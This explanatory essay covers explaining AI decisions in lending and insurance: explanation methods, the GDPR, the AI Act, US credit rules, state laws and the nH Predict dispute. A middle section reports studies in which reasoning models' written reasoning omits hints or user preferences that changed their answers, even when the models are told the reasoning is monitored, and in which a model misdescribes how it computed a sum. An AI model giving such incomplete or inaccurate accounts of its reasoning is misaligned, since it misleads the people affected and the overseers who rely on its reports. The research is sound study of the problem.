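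Bordt and colleagues think that disagreement matters most when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A company that builds a tool for diagnosing skin cancer wants its doctors to understand the tool. A lender that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that gives the applicant nothing to dispute. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In a dispute over a refusal, the lender wants the decision to stand and the applicant wants to overturn it.
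2. A complicated model has no single correct post-hoc explanation. The result depends on the method, its settings, the reference data, and which of several equally accurate models the lender has built.
3. The lender makes all these choices and can defend each of them as reasonable.
4. It can therefore select an explanation that suits it.
5. An outside examiner cannot show that the explanation is incorrect, because there is no correct one to compare it with. An examiner who has permission to query the model would do better to ignore the explanation and test the model directly.
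6. Post-hoc explanations therefore cannot serve the law's purposes in such disputes.

Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately make explanations misleading. Even without such techniques, a lender could get the explanation it wants by making ordinary technical choices.

The argument shows that lenders have this freedom, but not how often they abuse it. A regulator could limit that freedom by prescribing the method and the reference data, although the lender would still choose the model. A decision can also be fully explained even if it has no unique attribution. The two-condition rule has none, as the calculation above shows, yet a clerk can explain a refusal completely by reading out the rule. The applicant is protected in that case because they can compare the clerk's explanation with the rule itself.

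The advice to test the model directly is sound for a regulator with staff and query access. Most applicants have neither.

### A language model's account of itself

Suppose the lender replaces the network with a language model that reads each application and writes out its reasons. Nobody then has to choose an attribution method or a reference group. The language models best suited to this are reasoning models, which developers train to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Because the model produces its answer partly from this text, the reasoning can be a real cause of the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. But it can also leave out a factor that affected the answer.

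In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that for reasoning to be faithful, each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the text must include every critical cause. They also ask for sound logic, though they concede that this requirement isn't strict. It fits less well with the others, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to include its flaws.

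In one example, researchers gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. By tracing its internal computations (mechanistic interpretability), they found that it had combined a kind of lookup table, for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", with more exact calculation. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured omissions in twelve reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis.

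In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. In the rest, the reasoning omitted the apparent cause of the switch. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not consistently better. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key hint, 53.9% for the professor hint, and 35.5% for the hint about a supposed earlier conversation.

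These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main figures come from another AI model, which assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched the text for telltale phrases, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. The two methods would tend to differ when a model mentions the professor in passing and then presents the answer as its own conclusion.

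Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) returned to the same experiment and found that the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and in 94.7% of cases for one model. A lender that sent applicants only the final answer would therefore often withhold an influence recorded in its own files.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used a test that was closer to office work and less artificial than planting a hint in an exam question. They asked 15 models about contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied signs of the user's preferences. Sometimes the user's message summarised the preference. At other times the model had to infer it from raw emails or browsing history, or received it through a tool,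 as an AI agent would if it searched someone's files.

When a model's answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models mentioned this less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The latter difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. If a lender's AI agent found an email in which a manager complained about self-employed borrowers, and then recommended rejecting a self-employed applicant, its written reasoning might well discuss only the applicant's debts.

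Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think researchers read too much into omissions of this kind. In their tests on three small models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. But a few sentences can't describe all of a vast computation, so the reasoning could be incomplete without being false. To test whether the reasoning affected the answers, they replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

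They also had the models answer each question repeatedly. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

Part of this dispute is about terminology. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as separate from faithfulness, while Barez and colleagues treat it as part of faithfulness. The distinction is little help to a loan applicant, who receives only one letter. If that letter correctly reports a minor concern about debts but omits the address that decided the application, it will lead the applicant to pay down their debts.

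Models' explanations can also omit influences that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran models on real users' prompts, looked for odd behaviour, and edited the prompts to find its causes. One prompt asked for a story about two television shows from a list of 14. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs and described the show in its reasoning as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30 runs.

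Asking a model afterwards why it did something was no better. The researchers gave two models' explanations of their own behaviour to five other AI models and asked them to predict how edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. The five models predicted no better with the explanations than without them.

Many researchers nevertheless rely on the reasoning that models state. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the chain of thought accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

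### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not give an applicant what they need to win an appeal. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that an explanation must enable people to understand and challenge an automated decision (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). But *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the popular explanation methods cannot show that a particular decision was mistaken.

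Suppose the network refuses an applicant a loan of 10,000, and a counterfactual reveals that it would have approved 10,500. Since a larger loan is harder to repay, the network must be wrong about at least one of the two applications, but that is all the counterfactual shows, and the mistake could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a set of conditions sufficient to settle the model's decision. When an explanation conflicts with common sense, we can conclude at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant, as most models do. Common sense can also mislead, since a lender may have good legal reasons to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

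They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- *Incorrect data.* The applicant shows that the lender's file is wrong, and the model approves the corrected application.
- *Conflicting models.* Suppose the lender's procedure could have produced any of 100 equally good models, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person.
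- *Evidence the model never considered.* A student whom a detector accuses of cheating can produce handwritten notes and early drafts.

None of these is an explanation in the usual sense. Disagreement among models makes a decision doubtful without showing that it is wrong, since the 70 models that refuse the applicant may be correct. But a lender that learned of such a split could hardly keep treating its own model's answer as settled.

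Freiesleben and colleagues consider decisions that fail by the lender's own standards, such as refusing someone who would have repaid. They set aside complaints about the standards themselves. Huang and Grote begin with such a complaint, discrimination. The counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" gives an applicant a strong reason to contest the decision, even though it doesn't show that the employer misjudged the applicant's ability.

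Huang and Grote also set a lower standard. They ask whether the information is enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. Some explanations can meet this standard even if Freiesleben and colleagues are right that they do not prove an error.

However, the applicant has to receive the right counterfactual. Advice on how to succeed next time should mention things people can change, such as income, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they cannot change, such as race or age. One explanation will rarely serve both purposes, and an employer would rather send the advice. Checking one characteristic at a time is also not enough. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would interview her if she were a white man. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, from three for two characteristics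 to 31 for five.

### What partial explanations are good for

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept most of this evidence, because a tool does not have to be reliable to be useful. Bordt and colleagues themselves recommend such explanations for debugging and scientific discovery. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 52.9% of them partly for debugging. Of all respondents, 44.1% said explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. However, people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer, and 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

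Developers can tolerate bad explanations when debugging because they can test them. If SHAP indicates that the lender's network relies on addresses, the engineers can change the addresses on a thousand old applications and run them again. If the scores stay the same, the explanation misled them, but they have lost only a few hours. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* recommends treating explanations this way, as signals to use alongside other checks.

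Huang and Grote similarly propose letting applicants submit a limited number of altered applications to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the system. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model. The number of queries has to be limited because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants could also use the answers to game the system, by changing whatever improves their result without becoming more likely to repay.

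The limit also weakens Bordt and colleagues' claim that access to the model makes explanations redundant. An examiner with unlimited queries can ignore the explanation, but an applicant with ten queries and thirty inputs needs some idea of which inputs to test. If an attribution points to the address, the caseworker can resubmit the application with only the address changed. If the network then approves the loan, the applicant has grounds to ask for a review, even if the attribution method is unreliable in general.

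## What the law requires when AI helps decide about people

None of the laws in this section would make the lender let applicants query its model. What it must tell a refused applicant depends on where the applicant lives, and often on whether a person or a computer made the decision. These were the main rules in early December 2026:

| Rule | Who must inform whom | What they must tell them | Start date |
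|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | The organisation behind an automated decision informs the person, on request | The logic involved and the likely consequences | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | The maker of a high-risk system informs the organisations that use it | How to interpret the output, how accurate it is, where it fails | 2 December 2027 for credit, hiring and similar uses |
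| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation using the system informs the person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The lender informs the refused applicant | The specific main reasons | 1970s |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | The organisation informs the person, before the decision and after a bad outcome | That it uses an automated system, and the system's role | 1 January 2027 |
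| Privacy regulations (California) | The business informs the person, before use and on request | The system's purpose and logic, and the outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | A bank's model developers inform its reviewers and managers | How the model works, its risks and its limits | 1 May 2027 |

### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent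 must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what it does with their data. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the decisions for them. Neither article contains the word "explanation".

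In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two researchers at Oxford, wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied a year later that it contained no such right:

1. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding.
2. The binding list of safeguards in Article 22 omits it, although the European Parliament's draft had included it. The legislators therefore left it out on purpose.
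3. Articles 13 and 14 require "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation collects data, before it has decided anything. The phrase must therefore refer to how the system works in general, and Article 15 uses the same phrase.
4. People are therefore entitled to a general description of the system, but not to the reasons for their own result.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disputed this, arguing that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, and that it should at least enable them to exercise their other rights under the GDPR. An applicant who knows only that the lender's network "considers income and credit history" can hardly contest a refusal. The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because people can make an Article 15 request after the decision, when the organisation has a particular result to describe.

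### A refused phone contract

The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the CJEU, through a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused to sign or extend the contract because the customer, called CK in the court papers, had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. CK's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she complained to the Austrian data protection authority. An Austrian court finally found that the agency had broken the GDPR, according to the CJEU's press release, because it had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it couldn't.

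CK still did not get the information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, thought the agency had already done enough, although the agency had given only limited explanations. CK appealed to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU in February 2022 what an agency in this position has to do in practice. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025.

The CJEU held that people can demand a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a general description of credit scoring is not enough. CK had to be able to tell which of her personal data the agency had used, and how.

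The court added that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation satisfies the GDPR. Most people could not understand either one, even if it was complete. The lender therefore could not comply by sending an applicant its network's hundred thousand weights. It might come close with the three-weight model, because a short note could show how income, credit history and defaults added up to a refusal.

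The court suggested a more practical method, saying it might be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation does roughly this.

The ruling gives Selbst and Powles most of what they argued for, but it finds the right in Article 15, not Article 22, and the right covers only automated decisions. If a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at the network's score, the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The CJEU had already limited this defence in December 2023, when it held in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit agency, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer who nearly always follows the score would not take the case outside the GDPR. If the lender buys its scores from an agency, the applicant may have to ask the agency to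 explain them, as CK did.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the CJEU held that a country cannot fix the result in advance. Antunes argues in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (2025) that the case shows the need to revise laws that treat trade secrets as an automatic reason to deny access.

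The procedure's obvious weakness is that applicants have to argue for access to information they have not seen, but someone other than the company decides what stays secret. Even so, CK had to go through two Austrian courts and the CJEU to learn what she could ask for in a dispute over a €10 contract, and few refused borrowers would go that far.

### The AI Act and what the Digital Omnibus postponed

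The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and checking creditworthiness. They also include AI systems that serve as safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

Article 13 protects the organisation that buys a system, not the person it decides about. Makers must design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain the output. If the lender bought its network from a vendor, the vendor would have to give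 it these instructions, but the applicant could not demand a copy under Article 13.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets affected people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on the output of almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so the article also covers a loan officer who reads the system's score and then makes up her own mind. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

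The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days before that date. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the technical requirements (including Article 13) and the duties of makers and users. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include credit assessment according to National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The delay also covers a deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

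The Omnibus does not amend Article 86 or list it among the postponed provisions, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. An applicant could respond that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

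The exemption for older systems is a more lasting problem for applicants. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender introduces its network in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the lender could argue that the high-risk rules, including Article 86, never apply to that network, even though a competitor that starts two months later has to comply. The exemption is not permanent for systems intended for public authorities, whose makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

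In the meantime, borrowers also have rights under a 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, they can ask for a review by a person and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so it doesn't matter whether a computer decided alone.

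### The reasons an American lender must give

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used neural networks in credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Under its implementing rule, Regulation B, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*). The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. These requirements apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

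Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) notes that a lender's explanation is too vague if it only cites internal policies or says that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repayment. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

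The commentary also suggests how to choose the main reasons when a model gives points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which this applicant fell furthest behind. The two comparisons can point to different reasons:

| | Points for income | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 12 | 20 |
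| Average of people who only just passed | 22 | 25 |
| Average of all applicants | 16 | 32 |

Compared with the people who only just passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on income and 5 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 4 points behind on income and 12 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. The lender may use either method. With ten or twenty factors and room for about four reasons, the lender's choice of method may determine which ones the applicant is told about. SHAP's results also depend on the comparison group, and the regulator's commentary permits this here.

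A neural network does not assign points for lenders to compare. In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons and may not use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so. A footnote warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. The circular also explained that the notices discourage discrimination, teach applicants how to improve their credit standing, and give them a chance to correct mistakes.

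The bureau's sample forms contain a checklist of common reasons. Under a second circular, issued in September 2023, lenders could not tick the nearest item if it did not accurately describe what the model had used. For example, if an algorithm refused people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

A notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, from 12 May 2025. The bureau said it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its own enforcement back to what statutes require. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The bureau also said in the notice that much of its guidance went beyond the law, but it did not say this of either circular on credit refusals. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy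 Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from a consumer law group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and says the notice does not dispute the content of any of them.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, and applicants can still sue those that don't. But lenders no longer have the bureau's official view of how these duties apply to opaque models, and they have less reason to fear that the bureau will enforce them.

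### Colorado and California

State legislators have regulated AI decisions beyond credit. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring makers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with the narrower *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

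The law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It still applies if a human signs off on the decision. The organisation must give notice that it uses such a system. If the outcome is bad for the person, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can correct wrong data, though not a prediction or score, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

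Colorado's statute requires that the human reviewer who reconsiders a case have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the system's output. It does not expressly require the organisation to tell the person why the system scored them as it did, so they may have to rely on federal law to learn the main reasons. The organisation can also withhold trade secrets, provided it tells the person that it is doing so.

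The details depend on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. A first draft in August proposed what organisations must disclose after a bad outcome and what counts as meaningful human review, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). A revised draft followed in October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and their start date (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

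In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI, the maker of Grok, could delay Colorado's new AI law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so someone who receives no description cannot sue under it. Until 2030, organisations will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act.

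Businesses must comply from the same day with California's regulations under the state's consumer privacy law. These cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a narrower test than Colorado's. Before using such technology for a significant decision, a business must explain its purpose and, with some exceptions, offer people a way to opt out. Afterwards, people can ask for enough detail about the logic to understand how the system used their information to produce its output, and can ask how the business used that output. This is closer to the European standard than anything in Colorado's statute.

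Most loan applicants will get little from it, however. California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what people write on a loan application. Zweifel-Keegan notes that many automated systems may fall outside the regulations because of such limits in the underlying law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado will influence AI policy more widely because it covers data that California exempts. The California regulations matter more to people such as job applicants, who have no federal equivalent of the borrower's right to reasons.

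### Canada's rule for banks and insurers

Canada's federal financial regulator, OSFI, is mainly concerned with the danger a bad model poses to the bank using it. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. The guideline covers every kind of model, from a simple formula to machine learning. It expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and have people who did not develop a model review it before it is used.

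Under the guideline, how explainable a model needs to be may depend on its purpose, its autonomy, other regulations and its effect on customers. Reviewers should check that its outputs are "appropriately explainable" for the intended use. For "black box approaches", the bank should consider alternative controls. If the lender were a Canadian bank, it might restrict its network to small loans, monitor the results more closely or set aside extra capital. Managers can approve a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for those weaknesses or if the managers can justify using it anyway.

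Banks asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, and OSFI added some for each stage of a model's life. None of it requires a bank to write to applicants it refuses. The guideline could still help applicants indirectly, because reviewers who understand a model are better able to notice if it marks people down for their address.

### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose an applicant earns 26,000, defaulted on a loan eight months ago and lives in the Northgate district. The lender's network gives the applicant a risk score of 0.62, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.5. Its engineers rerun the application, changing one detail at a time. The score falls to 0.47 without the default and to 0.45 with an address in another district, so either change would have led to approval. With an income of 30,000, the score is 0.58, which is still too high.

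In the EU, the applicant asks for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, and the lender normally has a month to reply. It could write:

> A computer model refused your application without human involvement. It used your income, job and address, which you gave us, and your record of past loans, which a credit agency gave us. The model compares these with the records of earlier borrowers to estimate, from 0 to 1, the risk that an applicant will not repay. We refuse applications above 0.5, and yours scored 0.62. Your recent default and your address in Northgate raised your score most. We would have approved the loan if you had not defaulted (a score of 0.47) or if you had lived in Southgate (0.45). An income of 30,000 would not have changed the decision by itself. You can contest the decision, tell us your side and ask a member of our staff to review it.

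The CJEU did not prescribe this wording, and a lender might comply with less detail. But it would still have to explain, in language the applicant can follow, which data it used and how they led to this result.

If a loan officer had instead made the decision after seeing the score, the lender would have to explain how much weight she gave it and what else she considered, such as a conversation with the applicant's employer. Article 86 of the AI Act would require this once it clearly applies.

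In the US, the lender can send its reasons without waiting for a request, and the central part of the letter can be very short:

> We cannot approve your application. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - a recent default on a loan
> - the location of your home

The lender must also include a standard notice that federal law prohibits discrimination in lending, with the name of the agency that supervises the lender. Because it used a credit agency's report, it must name the credit agency and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. In Colorado, it would also tell the applicant that an automated system materially influenced the decision and how to ask for more information or a human review. The lender can include the Colorado information in the federal notice instead of sending a second letter.

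The American applicant learns which factors mattered, but not how much they mattered or what would have led to approval. The European applicant gets a fuller answer, but has to ask for it. Both letters must mention the address, though a lender might well prefer to omit it. Where people live often reflects their race or ethnicity, so mentioning the address gives the applicant reason to suspect discrimination. Alerting applicants to possible discrimination is one of the purposes that the 2022 circular gave for the notices. The American sample checklist has no item for a home's location. A lender that ticked only the box for past defaults would leave out a principal reason, a shortcut that the 2023 circular warned against.

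An applicant cannot tell from either letter whether the lender has done this. The law requires the reasons to be true, but under all these rules the lender works them out, and if the model is opaque, the lender needs a post-hoc method to do so. A regulator could at least rerun the model to check the European letter's statements about what would have changed the score.

### Whether any of these rules bans opaque models

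None of them prohibits models just for being technically opaque. The Canadian regulator, OSFI, is the most explicit. Its *Backgrounder* states that the guideline "does not prohibit any specific modeling approaches". Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some decisions because they are automated, whether or not the model is opaque. It covers the lender's two-condition rule, if a computer applies it alone, as much as the network.

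The American credit rules can nevertheless amount to a ban in particular cases:

1. A lender that refuses credit must be able to give the specific principal reasons.
2. The reasons must be factors that actually counted in the decision.
3. The Act makes no exception for models that are too complex to understand.
4. A lender that cannot identify those factors therefore cannot lawfully use the model to refuse people.

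The bureau drew this conclusion in a 2022 circular that it has since withdrawn, but the conclusion still follows from the Act and Regulation B. How many models it rules out depends on how accurately a lender must identify the factors. If a SHAP ranking is enough, it rules out almost none, but if lenders must prove that the ranking is faithful, many neural networks could fail because there is no settled way to measure faithfulness.

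The same reasoning applies in the EU, where a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The CJEU made this requirement easier to meet when it accepted that information about how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Companies can often supply that without understanding the model's inner workings. Article 13 of the AI Act could turn out stricter, since a maker must show that the system is transparent enough for others to interpret its output. The technical standards that would specify how transparent a system must be were among those that arrived late.

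European law is stricter about deliberate secrecy than about models that are hard to understand. A company can comply while using a neural network that nobody understands, but it cannot decide for itself to tell an applicant nothing because the method is a trade secret. Colorado is more lenient and lets an organisation withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so.

No rule described here adopts either of Rudin's proposals. Lenders may use an opaque model even if an equally accurate interpretable one exists, and they do not have to tell applicants how well an interpretable model would have done.

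## Who benefits from secrecy about AI systems

The law leaves the lender to decide much of what outsiders learn about its network, and the lender has interests of its own. Critics of AI companies and public agencies often say that these interests explain why so much stays hidden. Their charge can be put as an argument:

1. Decision-makers gain when outsiders know little about their systems.
2. They can usually choose how much to reveal.
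3. The reasons they give for secrecy, mainly the danger of gaming and the value of trade secrets, do not account for how much they withhold.
4. Some of the secrecy therefore serves decision-makers at the expense of the people they decide about.

An organization can benefit from secrecy without intending to. A lender, for example, might keep its error rates private out of habit and still benefit, because nobody can complain about figures they have never seen.

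The second premise is the easiest to defend. Even if nobody can follow the network's calculations, the lender can publish what the network predicts, what data it learned from and how many applicants it refuses. The main exception is a lender that buys its scores from a vendor under a contract not to discuss them, but in that case the vendor chose secrecy. The other two premises need evidence, and a good deal of it comes from an American insurance dispute.

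### The nH Predict case

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people. More than half of those eligible are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so an insurer that pays for less care keeps more of the money. Insurers can save a lot on post-acute care, the care patients get after a hospital stay. In 2022 a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, and 30 days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

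The subcommittee's majority staff wrote the report after reading more than 280,000 pages of documents from three large insurers. One of the insurers, CVS, had calculated that refusing requests for inpatient care saved it over $660 million in 2018. When CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it found that the model threatened profits because it approved cases the company thought should be refused.

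These documents show what insurers gain from refusals. Insurers also gain from secrecy, but only if outsiders would have objected had they known, and UnitedHealthcare's figures suggest that outsiders could know little. The company refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. But its overall refusal rate, which was public, rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators did not collect separate figures for each type of care, so the company could keep the rise from the public without withholding anything it had to report.

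Critics blame part of the rise on nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent group bought in 2020. The tool predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with similar past patients. For one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, it predicted 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

Cofone's June 2026 essay, *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson quoted in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) said that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps to inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. Both accounts could be accurate. If employees make every decision but must keep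 stays within 1% of a prediction, the tool strongly influences those decisions without formally making them.

The Senate staff left open whether technology or people caused the rise in refusals, and the timing does not show which did. UnitedHealth told a court that it began using nH Predict in July 2019, but refusals rose only to 10.9% in 2020. The steeper increases came in 2021 and 2022, after the company began moving post-acute care to naviHealth and while it was introducing other automation. In tests of one of these other tools, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. The company attributed the additional refusals to the tool finding evidence against the requests that earlier reviewers had missed.

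Patients' families sued in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Cofone explains that the 90% is the approximate share of appeals that patients won, according to the lawsuit. It isn't the error rate for all refusals. If the insurer refused 10,000 people, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win, but those results would be weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals, since the people who appeal may be those with the strongest cases. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, by the health policy research group KFF, adds that an insurer may give in on an appeal because the next stage is an independent review, and losing there would hurt the plan's public rating.

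Even so, an insurer that reverses nine in ten of the refusals patients appeal has good reason to check the ones they don't. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. The company could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early, or to approve claims from patients likely to appeal while still refusing similar claims from others.

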